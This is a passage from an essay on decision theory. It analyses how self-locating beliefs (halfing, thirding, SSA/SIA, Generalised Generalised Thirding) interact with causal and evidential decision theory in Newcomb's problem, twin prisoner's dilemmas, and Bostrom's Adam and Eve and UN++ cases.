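At the usual stakes the difference does not matter, because 1/4 and 1/3 are both far above 1/1001. It starts to matter when the two boxes hold more similar amounts. Let M be the amount the opaque box may hold and T the amount in the transparent box.

A CDT agent gains M from one-boxing if it is the simulation and loses T if it is real. If its credence that it is the simulation is s, its expected gain from one-boxing is sM − (1 − s)T. It therefore takes one box when M/T is greater than (1 − s)/s, which is 3 for a halfer and 2 for a thirder.

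An EDT agent also treats its choice as evidence about what it does in the other position. Suppose it is certain that the two choices match. On heads, one-boxing costs the real agent T. On tails, the real agent gets M if both choose one box and T if both choose two, so the gain is M − T whether the agent making the calculation is real or simulated. If its credence in tails is t, the expected gain is

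t(M − T) − (1 − t)T = tM − T

It takes one box when M/T is greater than 1/t, which is 2 for a halfer and 1.5 for a thirder. The ex ante calculation replaces t with the prior probability of tails, 1/2, so one-boxing is the best policy when M/T is greater than 2.

Here are the thresholds, with the expected gains from one-boxing when M is $2,500 and T is $1,000:

| | One-box if M/T is above | Gain at $2,500 and $1,000 | Choice |
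|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, halfing | 3 | −$125 | Both boxes |
| CDT, thirding | 2 | +$167 | One box |
| EDT, halfing | 2 | +$250 | One box |
| EDT, thirding | 1.5 | +$667 | One box |
| Ex ante | 2 | +$250 | One box |

For a CDT agent facing these boxes, the answer to Sleeping Beauty settles the choice. The agent should take both boxes if its credence that it is the simulation should be 1/4, as halfers hold, and one box if that credence should be 1/3, as thirders hold. But if halfing is correct, an agent also has to know whether to follow CDT or EDT. If thirding is correct, the same problem arises when the larger prize is $1,750 instead of $2,500, because a CDT thirder then expects to lose $83 by one-boxing and an EDT thirder expects to gain $167. So whichever credence is correct, it doesn't determine the choice at all stakes. It fails to do so when the ratio of the larger prize to the smaller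 is between 2 and 3 for halfers, or between 1.5 and 2 for thirders.

As with Beauty's coupons and the driver, CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing match the ex ante optimum, and the other two pairings lose money at some stakes. At $2,500, a CDT halfer takes both boxes and averages $1,625, but would average $1,875 by taking one. At $1,750, an EDT thirder takes one box and averages $125 less than it would by taking both.

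The CDT halfer's choice also depends on where the predictor's errors come from. Neal mentions in his 2006 paper that a predictor could run a highly accurate simulation and still make many errors if a careless assistant introduced them afterwards. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent once, but the assistant reverses the result a quarter of the time. The forecast is again right 75% of the time. The simulation now certainly exists, however, so halfers and thirders both give 1/2 to being it. If the simulation takes one box, the probability that the opaque box is full rises from 1/4 to 3/4, so the expected gain under CDT is

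1/2 × M/2 − 1/2 × T

This is positive when M/T is above 2. EDT and the ex ante calculation give the same threshold, so everyone agrees. At $2,500, the CDT halfer expects to gain $125 from one-boxing instead of losing $125, although each policy is worth exactly as much ex ante as it was with the coin. (If the predictor relies on several unreliable simulations, Neal finds in his 2026 paper that the agent may do best to choose at random.)

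### Predicting without simulating

The argument fails if the agent knows that the predictor doesn't simulate the agent. A commenter, Wolfgang, objected to Aaronson that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that people could base the choice on any feeling or memory they liked, so whoever can predict the choice can predict the rest of their behavior. Another commenter doubted this, since people have limited computing power and can't base a decision on anything they like. It also seems relevant that most people wouldn't try.

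Wolfgang later argued that if Aaronson's simulation argument became famous and everyone accepted it, a predictor could be very accurate without simulating anybody. It would only need to check whether someone knew the argument. The opaque box would then almost certainly be full, and Wolfgang thought the best choice would obviously be to take both boxes.

In his 2026 paper, Neal describes a predictor that makes the same forecast for everyone. It finds out what most people in some population would do and fills the box if the majority would take one. Suppose the participants know that the proportion of one-boxers is either 70% or 30%, and think these equally likely. A participant who considers herself typical should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority. If she takes one box, the probability that it is full is

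(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

If she takes both, it is 0.3. That is enough for an EDT agent to take one box at the usual stakes, even though the predictor may know nothing about her in particular. A CDT agent has no reason to think she is a simulation, so she takes both boxes.

If an agent doesn't know the predictor's method, its uncertainty about the method plays the same role as the coin. With $1,000,000 at stake, a CDT thirder should take one box if it thinks there is more than a 1/1000 chance that the predictor runs an accurate simulation. For a CDT halfer, the chance has to be above 2/1001. So at these stakes the argument works even if the agent thinks a simulation is unlikely, but it gives no reason to one-box when the agent knows that the predictor uses statistics.

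One reply is that an agent can be in two places, in the relevant sense, without being fully simulated. Nate Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, imagines a weak predictor named Omicron that can't predict what you will draw but can easily predict whether you will one-box. Omicron never contained all of you, but it could well have contained the procedure you use to decide simple problems. Soares thinks his decision procedure can control what happens after each of its instances, including the one in Omicron, though he doesn't think he personally can control the past.

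Cooper and colleagues suggest something similar for CDT. Perhaps an agent should identify with anything that has the right behavior or function. If it believes that the prediction will match its act exactly, it could treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself and give some credence to being that copy. Under this proposal the agent affects either the prediction or the physical act, depending on whether it is the copy or the physical agent, whereas in functional decision theory its choice determines both.

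One-boxers need a standard of similarity that counts the predictor as similar to the agent but not the smoking lesion, and such a standard is hard to find. If matching behavior is enough, the lesion seems to qualify. In the version where everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the lesion matches the agent's choice as well as any forecast could. An agent that gave some credence to being the lesion might then refrain from smoking, even under CDT. A stricter standard, which requires the other thing to reason as the agent does, excludes the lesion but also excludes a predictor that relies on head size or school grades.

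Such a credence is also hard to interpret. SSA and SIA both count observers who have the agent's evidence. A statistical forecast has no evidence or experiences, so neither rule counts it, and both give zero credence to being one. Anyone who assigns a higher credence is using neither of the standard answers to Sleeping Beauty.

### Whose money the simulation cares about

The calculations so far assume that the simulation cares about the real agent's money. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated person would find in the box. Aaronson answered that it didn't matter. The simulation might find the million, find nothing, or vanish as soon as it had chosen. Knowing that you might be simulated should change what you do, but your goal is still to make the real you richer.

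Suppose instead that the simulation cares only about itself, and that the predictor will switch it off once it has chosen. Then it gains nothing from either choice. The $1,000,000 drops out of the CDT calculation, which leaves

Gain from one-boxing (CDT, selfish) = −(1 − s) × $1,000

A selfish CDT agent with credence s = 1/2 that it is the simulation expects to lose $500 by taking one box. It takes both boxes unless it is certain that it is the simulation.

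Neal recognized in 2006 that this assumption is needed. He supposes either that the simulated person has sympathy for the real one or that both intended to give the money to charity. At the usual stakes, a little sympathy is enough. If the simulation values a dollar for the real agent as much as w dollars for itself, a CDT agent with s = 1/2 takes one box whenever w is above 1/1000. But in the coin version with $2,500 and $1,000, a CDT thirder needs w above 0.8.

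A selfish EDT agent can still take one box, because its choice is evidence of what its simulation did. But it counts only the money it gets if it is real, which in the coin version raises its threshold for one-boxing from 2 to 3 if it is a halfer and from 1.5 to 2 if it is a thirder. So at $2,500, an EDT halfer takes one box if it cares about the real agent's money wherever it is, and both boxes if it cares only about its own. Its decision rule and its credence of 1/4 that it is the simulation are the same in both cases, so the difference in choice comes from its values.

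Aaronson noticed that his assumption conflicts with the usual solution to Elga's Dr. Evil case. In that solution, Dr. Evil surrenders because he might be the duplicate, in which case he would want to avoid torture regardless of how surrendering affects the original's plans. Aaronson's tentative explanation is that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what the simulation wants. It might receive the same reward as the real person or the opposite one, or its only goal might be to make the real person richer. Since the problem specifies only the real person's reward, he thinks one could argue for focusing on that.

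This is weaker than a reason to care about the real person. If the same reward and the opposite reward are equally likely, they cancel out, and only the possibility that the simulation has no separate goals favors one-boxing. That possibility may be enough when the real agent could gain a thousand times what it could lose, but is much less likely to be enough when it could gain only 2.5 times as much.

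### Evidence of being real, and twins in different shoes

An agent might also have evidence that it is real, though a note on the website of Constructor Theory, a research program in physics, argues that this is impossible if the simulation is perfect. If the copy and the original could tell which they were, they would know different things, and the simulation wouldn't be perfect.

If the simulation contained a sign saying "you are the simulation", an unselfish simulated agent would take one box so that the predictor would put in the million. The real CDT agent would see no sign, conclude that it was real, and take both boxes. It would get $1,001,000, and the prediction would be wrong. To predict accurately, the predictor therefore has to keep such clues out of the simulation.

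A less accurate predictor might leave an agent some clues about whether it is simulated, and how much they matter depends on the stakes. With $1,000,000 in the opaque box, an agent that starts at s = 1/2 would need evidence more than 1,000 times as likely for a real agent as for a simulated one for CDT to recommend taking both boxes. With $2,500 in the box, CDT recommends one-boxing only if s is above 2/7. A thirder who faces the coin version starts at 1/3, so evidence only 1.25 times as likely for a real agent would make it indifferent.

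In a twin prisoner's dilemma, the two agents can be plainly different. Cooper and colleagues mention twins who wear shoes of different colors. If the color plays no part in how they decide, each twin's choice is still excellent evidence about the other's. But a twin who can see her own shoes knows which one she is, so she has no self-locating uncertainty for CDT to use. (A selfish twin who follows CDT would defect even if she were uncertain.)

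Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give credence to positions that conflict with what it sees. A twin in blue shoes can give some credence to being the twin in red ones. That may let CDT take account of the link between their choices, but it is strange for her to believe this when she can see that her shoes are blue. Her credence seems to measure how closely the other twin's choice depends on hers, which she couldn't learn from evidence about who she is.

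People who believe in acausal influence have a further reason to be dissatisfied with the simulation argument, which is that it doesn't seem to explain why one-boxing is attractive. Suppose you play Newcomb's game hundreds of times for play money before playing once for real. You change your mind at the last second, follow absurd chains of reasoning, and try to fool yourself about what you will do. The opaque box is still full every time you take it alone and empty every time you take both. When you then play for real money, taking one box may well seem obvious, even if you have never wondered whether you are a simulation.

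A causal theorist can accept all these results and still point out that you would have won 1,000 more in every round by taking both boxes. The practice rounds are also most persuasive when the predictor can anticipate even the choices you make on a whim or to trick it. It is hard to imagine it doing that without a very detailed model of you, and a model that detailed might be the simulation Aaronson had in mind.

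## Can self-locating beliefs be built to give one-boxing in general?

The simulation argument gives a CDT agent a reason to take one box when the predictor runs a copy of it. Many predictors and twins don't run copies, and they may respond to the agent's policy in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues therefore start instead from how each part of a problem depends on the agent's policy, then look for self-locating beliefs under which CDT endorses the ex ante optimal policy.

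### Dependants and transformation functions

A "dependant" is any part of the world whose behavior varies with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. The agent is also a dependant at the moment it acts. Each dependant has a dependence function F, which gives its behavior for every policy the agent might have. If p is the agent's probability of one-boxing, the 75% accurate predictor fills the opaque box with probability F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. The function gives only what the agent should expect given its policy, whether or not the link is causal.

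The agent then divides its credence among all the points at which some dependant acts. Because a twin or predictor may not simply copy the agent, the agent also needs a "transformation function" to describe what its choice would do at each point. For each act the agent might choose, this function gives the probabilities of what the dependant would do if the agent were in the dependant's position. An exact copy does the same act as the agent. If a predictor's careless assistant reverses a quarter of the results, choosing one box leads to a full box with probability 3/4, and choosing both leads to a full box with probability 1/4.

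The agent then tests whether a policy is ratifiable in the same way the absent-minded driver did, but uses the transformation functions to work out what an act would cause at each position. Cooper and colleagues add that neither the credences nor the transformation functions may depend on the payoffs. Otherwise an agent could justify almost any act by choosing beliefs to suit it.

### Dorothea and Theodora

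Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma. The police have caught the twins Dorothea and Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora will take a drug that stops her from forming memories, and will wake twice to make her choice. If she defects at either waking, it counts as defecting. Each twin cares only about herself, and Dorothea's payoffs are:

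| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Defecting is worth 2 more to Dorothea whatever Theodora does, so without any self-locating uncertainty, CDT recommends it. But the twins reason in similar ways. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking, independently, with probability

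F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Dorothea's ex ante expected utility is

2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

She gets 2 whenever she defects, and another 3 whenever Theodora cooperates twice. (The paper's main text omits the square from this formula, but its results depend on it. Without the square, the best p would be about 0.79 instead of 0.88.) Always cooperating and always defecting are both worth 25/12, or about 2.08. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, worth 2.19, and the worst is to cooperate with probability 0.36, worth 1.68.

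Dorothea can bring self-locating beliefs into this by imagining that Theodora runs three independent simulations of her at each waking. Theodora then does what the majority did with probability 5/6, and the opposite with probability 1/6. The majority cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which equals F(p). The two wakings produce six simulations, and there is one real Dorothea, so generalised thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation.

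If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating at that waking by 2/3. That is worth 3 to the real Dorothea, provided that Theodora also cooperates at her other waking, which has probability F(p). Multiplying these together gives 4p(1 − p)F(p), so

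Gain from cooperating (CDT) = 6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | CDT gain from cooperating | Ratifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | −2/7 | yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | 0 | yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | −2/7 | no |

Dorothea can therefore settle on the best policy, the worst policy, or always defecting. The worst policy is unstable. The gain is positive between 0.36 and 0.88, so if she became slightly more inclined to cooperate, she would want to cooperate more, and if she became slightly less inclined, she would want to defect. But always defecting is stable, because if she expects every simulation to defect, she also expects that no single simulation can change the majority.

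The same thing can happen with Newcomb's boxes. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. If the agent takes one box with probability p in every position, then

Gain from one-boxing (CDT) = 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000

The best p is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal shows that this policy is stable, because an agent that drifted from it in either direction would want to return. At p = 0, however, the formula gives a loss of $250 for switching to one box, so an agent that expects to take both boxes has no reason to change and gets $1,000. When the predictor runs only one simulation, CDT recommends one-boxing whatever the agent expects to do elsewhere. The argument for one-boxing is weaker if the predictor runs extra simulations to make its forecast more reliable.

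### Which kinds of dependence simulations can reproduce

An exact simulation model, like Theodora's, exists only for some dependence functions. Cooper and colleagues prove that the function has to be a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts, with no negative coefficients. The term −(4/3)p³ seems to rule Theodora out, but the polynomial can use the probability of defecting, 1 − p, as well as p:

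F(p) = (1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³

The four terms correspond to samples in which none, one, two or all three of the simulations cooperate.

A dependant that cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p) has no such model. It never cooperates if the agent always does the same thing, and always cooperates if the agent tosses a fair coin. Suppose it decides by looking at N simulations. If all N defect, it has to defect too, because it would see the same result if the agent always defected. But if the agent tosses a fair coin, all N simulations defect with probability 1/2^N, so the dependant would sometimes defect when it should always cooperate.

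Simulations can still approximate any continuous dependence function F. The dependant runs N simulations, notes how often they cooperate, and does what F prescribes for an agent that cooperates with that frequency. As N increases, the approximation becomes arbitrarily close, and its best policies approach those of the original problem.

In a second version of the twins' story, Dorothea takes medication that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random. If she intends to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks the probability that Theodora cooperates at both wakings is also 0.8p + 0.1, so the probability at each waking is √(0.8p + 0.1). The ex ante value is 2.1 + 0.8p, so Dorothea should always intend to cooperate. No polynomial in p equals this square root, but if Theodora runs N simulations at each waking, the CDT gain from cooperating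 is positive, at about 0.8/(2N + 1). Once N is large enough, always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy.

Taking limits has two drawbacks. Dorothea's credence that she is the real Dorothea is 1/(2N + 1), which approaches zero as the approximation improves, so no definite belief remains in the limit. It is also too easy for a policy to be the limit of ratifiable ones, since adding tiny wiggles to the approximations in the right places can make almost any policy qualify. The ex ante optimal policies are distinctive because ratifiable policies approach them for every choice of approximations.

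### Generalised Generalised Thirding

A CDT agent tests one policy at a time, so its model only has to reproduce how the dependants respond to small changes in that policy. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the imagined simulations differ from one policy to another. Such a local model exists for a policy exactly when the dependence function is differentiable there.

One simulation per waking is then enough for the medicated Dorothea. If she expects to cooperate, she can suppose that Theodora cooperates with probability 0.95 if the simulation cooperates and 0.53 if it defects. She assigns probability 1/3 to being real, where cooperating lowers her payoff by 1.6 on average, and 2/3 to being a simulation, where it raises her payoff by 1.2. Her expected gain from cooperating is 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 = 4/15, so she has no reason to deviate.

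Their final step, Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), drops the simulations altogether. Suppose the agent shifts its policy slightly towards an act a. GGT describes the dependant's response with two quantities, a target and a speed. The target is the behavior that the transformation function τ gives for a. The speed is a weight ρ, which compares how fast the dependant moves towards its target with how fast the agent moves towards a. If the agent moves from policy π a small fraction ε of the way towards a, the dependant's behavior becomes approximately

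F(π) + ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F(π))

The agent's credence in being at position s is then

ρ(s) × expected visits to s / sum over all positions s′ of [ρ(s′) × expected visits to s′]

where ρ(s) is the weight of the dependant that acts at s. If every dependant is an exact copy with a weight of 1, this is just generalised thirding. If a dependant runs N simulations of the agent, N is a suitable weight, and GGT gives the same credences as the simulation model.

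Cooper and colleagues' main theorem is that, in all problems with differentiable dependence, a policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent with GGT beliefs if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante expected utility to first order. No shift can improve an ex ante optimal policy, so such a policy is always ratifiable. Tewolde and colleagues use the same condition for problems in which the agent makes every decision itself and has merely forgotten where it is.

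The proof extends the one for the driver, where the slope of the ex ante value was the CDT gain times the expected number of junctions. A small shift in the agent's policy now moves each dependant by an amount proportional to ρ, so each expected visit counts ρ times. The total weight, which is the denominator of the credence formula, therefore replaces the number of junctions:

Slope of ex ante value = total weight × CDT gain

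For the unmedicated Dorothea, the slope is 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2. The total weight is 7, and her CDT gain is one seventh of the slope.

### Problems that no such belief can handle

The theorem doesn't cover predictors that respond abruptly. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent has any probability above zero of drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. The ex ante optimal policy is never to drink.

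An agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is good. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is somehow the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink either way. So any credence at all in being real gives it a reason to drink, and the best policy isn't ratifiable.

This holds for any theory of self-locating belief that is "faithful" and not "fanciful". A faithful theory gives the agent some credence in being any exact copy of itself that has a positive probability of existing. It also has the agent believe that choosing an act makes such a copy more likely to do that act than choosing any other act would. A fanciful theory sometimes has the agent give credence to positions that have no chance of occurring under the agent's policy. GGT is faithful and not fanciful. To keep the agent from drinking, a theory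 would have to let it doubt that it is the real agent at all, or let it believe that it might be holding a poisoned bottle when its policy guarantees the bottle is safe. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to theories like Lewis's version of halfing, in which learning one's position can also change one's beliefs about later events.

The impossibility applies only to a demon that can detect any probability of drinking, however small. Suppose the demon instead runs 1,000 simulations and poisons the wine if the agent drinks in any of them. The best policy is then to drink with a probability of about five in a million, and CDT with thirding endorses it. It would be strange for a predictor that works by watching behavior to detect arbitrarily small probabilities, but not for one that can read the agent's program.

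The positive results also require all the dependants to randomise independently. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that CDT accepts at an expected loss. In the version that Cooper and colleagues use, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline. The predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the agent and its simulation toss separate coins, the best policy is to buy a random box, for an average profit of 50 cents, and CDT with thirding recommends this. If they have to share a coin, any box the agent buys will be empty, so it should decline. But whatever the agent believes about its simulation, at least one box has at least an even chance of holding $3. If the agent is real, it expects to profit from buying that box, and if it is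 a simulation that expects its counterpart to decline, it loses nothing by paying, so CDT recommends paying.

Alternatively, the agent could suppose that the predictor reads its whole policy instead of sampling its acts. That seems more realistic for a predictor with access to source code, but it can make the best policy unratifiable. Suppose the predictor in the two-box offer runs four simulations. If all four take the same box, it puts $3 in the other. If all four decline, it puts $3 in a box chosen at random. Otherwise, it fills neither. The best policy is to take a box only about 4.6% of the time, and to choose the same favorite in about 79% of those cases. Beliefs based on sampled acts make this policy ratifiable. But an agent that believes it is setting the policy the predictor reads would always choose the less favored box. If the agent is real, that box is more likely to be full,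 and if the agent is in the predictor, choosing that box causes the predictor to fill the favorite.

### Are these credences or a decision rule restated?

GGT doesn't give the agent one set of credences. Any weight will do if it is large enough for the transformation function to yield genuine probabilities. A simulation model has the same freedom, since Theodora could always run an extra simulation and ignore it. Here are three permissible sets of beliefs for the medicated Dorothea when she expects to cooperate, with her own weight fixed at 1:

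| Theodora's weight | Credence that she is Dorothea | CDT gain from cooperating | Total weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 4/15 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 4/25 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1/41 | 4/205 | 0.8 |

Her evidence is the same in every row. A larger weight makes her more confident that she is in Theodora's position, but also makes her think her choice has less effect there. These changes cancel out, and the last column is always the slope of her ex ante value. She could have found that slope, and therefore her ratifiable policies, without forming any belief about who she is.

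A defender can reply that evidence about how a dependant works could settle the weights. If Dorothea discovered that Theodora was running three simulations at each waking, the thirder's credence would be 6/7, and anyone who knew the setup could check it by counting. Evidence of this kind matters to an ordinary thirder. The predictor that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent and the one with the careless assistant have the same dependence function, and a CDT thirder takes one box at the same stakes with either. But its credence that it is the simulation is 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. The dependence function therefore determines what the agent should do, but not how likely it should think it is that it is the simulation.

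If there are no simulations to count, the agent could adopt the convention of always using the smallest permissible weight. For exact copies, that weight is 1, which gives the usual thirder credences. For looser connections, the results are stranger. In one of Neal's examples, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorized a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each can defect by redirecting her payment, which gets her $1,000 and gives the other nothing. Suppose Alice's knowledge is equivalent to having watched 2a similar people make this choice, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice is then slight further evidence about what people like her do. If she cooperates, Sue's probability of cooperating is 1/2 + 1/(4a + 2), and if she defects, it is 1/2 − 1/(4a + 2). An EDT agent cooperates if she has seen fewer than about 1,000 people.

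If we treat this as a dependence function and use the smallest weight, an Alice who expects to cooperate has a credence of 1/(a + 2) that she is Sue. The credence is 1/3 after two observations and 1/102 after two hundred. With these credences, a CDT agent also cooperates if she has seen fewer than about 1,000 people. But strangers' choices are no evidence about which embezzler Alice is, and she could find that out by looking at her passport. She learns from them how much her own choice reveals about Sue's, which is the quantity EDT uses directly.

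Neal thinks Alice should give no credence to being Sue. He points out that if Sue counts as a rough simulation of Alice, she is just as good a simulation of any other embezzler of the same type. His CDT agent doubts who she is only when the predictor produces a conscious simulation of her in particular, so Alice defects. Her credence then depends on ordinary evidence about who she is, but CDT no longer recommends the policy she would have chosen in advance.

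The wider beliefs have some merit. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects that fitting credence to a decision rule could require an agent to change its beliefs when its values change. The wider beliefs avoid this objection because they don't depend on the payoffs. They might also make sense on a functional view of identity. On that view, Alice is asking where the process now making her decision is located, and if Sue's choice depends on the same process, part of the answer may be "in Sue". The weight would then measure how much of Sue's behavior comes from that process. Cooper and colleagues also say openly that they aim to find beliefs that would justify good policies, and showing that such beliefs exist is an achievement even if nobody would arrive at them from the evidence alone.

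However, the functional view requires the dependence to come from shared reasoning, while GGT accepts any dependence that the agent's policy reveals, including that of the smoking lesion. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, and the agent has no other way to detect the lesion, then the lesion has the same dependence function as an exact copy. With a weight of 1, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to being in the lesion's position, where "refraining" would raise its chance of escaping cancer from 0.01 to 0.99. It expects to gain 1/2 × $980,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $489,500 by not smoking. A CDT agent with these beliefs therefore gives up smoking, as an EDT agent would, unless it has some reason to leave the lesion out of its list of dependants.

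## When self-locating credence makes a choice look like influence over chance

In the cases Cooper and colleagues consider, a predictor or twin responds to the agent's policy, and they design self-locating beliefs to match that dependence. Under the standard rules, SSA and SIA, a choice can also be evidence about something that doesn't respond to the agent, such as a passing deer or a lottery draw. An EDT agent that takes this evidence at face value will act as though it could influence chance.

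### Adam, Eve and the deer

In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They know that if they have a child, they must leave Eden and will have billions of descendants. They follow SSA with the universal reference class, which contains every intelligent observer who will ever exist.

A serpent tells them that they can have sex without worrying about pregnancy. Going by ordinary evidence, Eve would put the risk at about 1/2. But if she conceives, there will be N people in all, and the probability that a random one of them is among the first two is only 2/N. If she doesn't conceive, that probability is 1. With N at 2 billion, her credence that she will conceive if they have sex is

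(1/2 × 2/N) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/N) ≈ 2/N = one in a billion

In the next case, Lazy Adam, the couple have a method of having a child that never fails. Adam doesn't feel like hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Let d be the prior chance of a deer, and N the total number of people if none comes. Under SSA, the world with a deer has weight d × 2/2 and the world without one has weight (1 − d) × 2/N, so

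P(deer, given the resolve) = d / (d + (1 − d) × 2/N)

Bostrom sets d at 1/10,000. Adam's credence then depends on how many people there will be if the deer stays away:

| People in all if no deer comes | Adam's credence in a deer |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 50% |
| 2 million | 99% |
| 2 billion | 99.999% |

Adam can use the same method to expect a deer on several mornings in a row, but the number of people required grows quickly. Even odds require about 200 million people for two particular mornings and about 2 × 10⁴⁰ for ten.

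The method also seems to work on the past. Adam shuffles a pack of cards, and the couple later resolve to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top. They can then be almost certain that the queen is on top, though Adam finished shuffling before they chose the card.

### What EDT and CDT recommend

Suppose a deer is worth 1 to Adam and leaving Eden costs him 1,000. If N is 2 billion, an EDT agent values the resolve at 0.99999 × 1 − 0.00001 × 1,000, or about 0.99. Without the resolve, the population size doesn't depend on the deer, so the expected value is only 0.0001. An EDT Adam therefore makes the resolve and rests.

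A CDT Adam knows that the resolve won't affect whether a deer comes. If his credence that one will come is p, the resolve is worth p − 1,000(1 − p), and doing nothing is worth p. He does nothing unless he is already certain that a deer will come. The two Adams can agree on every probability and still choose differently, as in Newcomb's problem. Like taking one box, the resolve is evidence of something good that it doesn't cause.

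The serpent's advice is harder for CDT, because sex does cause pregnancy. Suppose there is already a fact about whether Eve would conceive if they had sex today. If she is certain they won't have sex, this fact makes no difference to the population, so her credence that she would conceive stays at 1/2. If she is certain they will, her credence falls almost to zero. In between, it is about (1 − q)/2, where q is her credence that they will have sex. If she would accept a risk of one in a billion but not of one in two, both choices are ratifiable. Whichever choice she expects to make will look right to her, as it did to the driver on the three-junction road.

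### UN++

Adam and Eve's situation can't recur, but Bostrom describes a similar one that people might be able to bring about. In 2100 an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns of a series of possible gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of happening. They would damage human settlements without destroying them. For each burst that happens, UN++ resolves to build enough space colonies to multiply the number of humans who will ever live by m. Under SSA, the probability of each burst, given this plan, becomes

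(0.9 × 1/m) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/m) = 9/(m + 9)

If m is 1,000, the probability of a given burst is less than 1%. With ten possible bursts, UN++ can be about 91% confident that none will happen, although the chance of that is one in ten billion on the astronomical evidence alone. If all ten did happen, UN++ would have to multiply the human population by 10³⁰, and Bostrom doubts that such a plan is feasible.

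Bostrom notes that a non-causal theory such as EDT would recommend the plan if the bursts were bad enough. CDT rejects the plan if the absence of bursts would be mere coincidence. But some theories of causation might count a long enough run of such coincidences as causation. On those theories, UN++ would have reason to think it could stop the bursts if it expected to adopt the plan, but not if it expected to reject the plan. Bostrom concludes that UN++ should choose whatever it first guesses it will choose, much like the CDT Eve.

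An appendix to "Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption", a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, describes a case where the instability goes in the opposite direction. The predictor in Newcomb's problem either has already acted or will watch the agent choose and then fill the box based on that choice. A reliable "Metapredictor" tells the agent that the agent will either take both boxes before the predictor acts or take one box afterward. If a CDT agent expects to take both, it thinks its choice will determine what goes into the box, so it should take one. If it expects to take one, it thinks the contents are already fixed, so it should take both.

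### Does Adam have any power over the deer?

Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't commit anyone to believing in psychokinesis. Adam's resolve is evidence of a deer but doesn't cause one to appear, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. An observer outside the reference class, who knew everything Adam knew except which person he was, would still put the chance of a deer at 1/10,000 after learning of the resolve.

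To work out what would have happened if Adam had made the resolve, Bostrom keeps the laws and the prior history as close as possible to the actual ones, as causal theorists usually do. The deer then start the morning where they actually did, and no law connects them with people's plans for children. So no deer would have come, and Adam would have been rational but mistaken. He can't correct the mistake by reasoning as we do, because he doesn't know that we will exist. If he did, he would infer from his resolve that no deer was coming, since only the deer's absence would have led to us.

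Bostrom argues that in UN++, even if we have good reason to think that we could adopt the plan and that the bursts wouldn't happen if we did, it doesn't follow that we have the power to prevent them. If we don't adopt the plan, it is false that adopting it would have prevented them. SSA also makes it extremely improbable that anyone will ever carry out the plan, because either an astonishing coincidence would follow or we would turn out to be among the very first of an enormous number of people.

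The same is true of Adam. Suppose that, before considering his position in history, he thinks he is 50% likely to make the resolve and will otherwise remain childless. SSA lowers that probability to about 1 in 10,000. But this doesn't discourage an Adam who follows EDT, because he evaluates the resolve on the assumption that he makes it.

Bostrom shows that Adam needn't believe he moves deer, but an EDT agent can accept the whole argument and still make the resolution. Bostrom distinguishes evidence from causal power, as causal theorists do when they recommend taking both boxes, and EDT's defenders already reject that distinction as a guide to action.

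There are also objections to Adam's credence. John Leslie, who defends the doomsday argument (similar reasoning for the conclusion that humanity will end sooner than we would otherwise expect), denies that Eve should dismiss the risk of pregnancy. He thinks the reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is already as good as determined. Bostrom disagrees and adds that we can suppose Eve's world is deterministic. Milan Ćirković suggests that the cases may be less troubling because nobody could be sure enough that all the conditions hold, for example that there are no aliens anywhere. Bostrom replies that more realistic assumptions would reduce the shifts in probability but not remove them.

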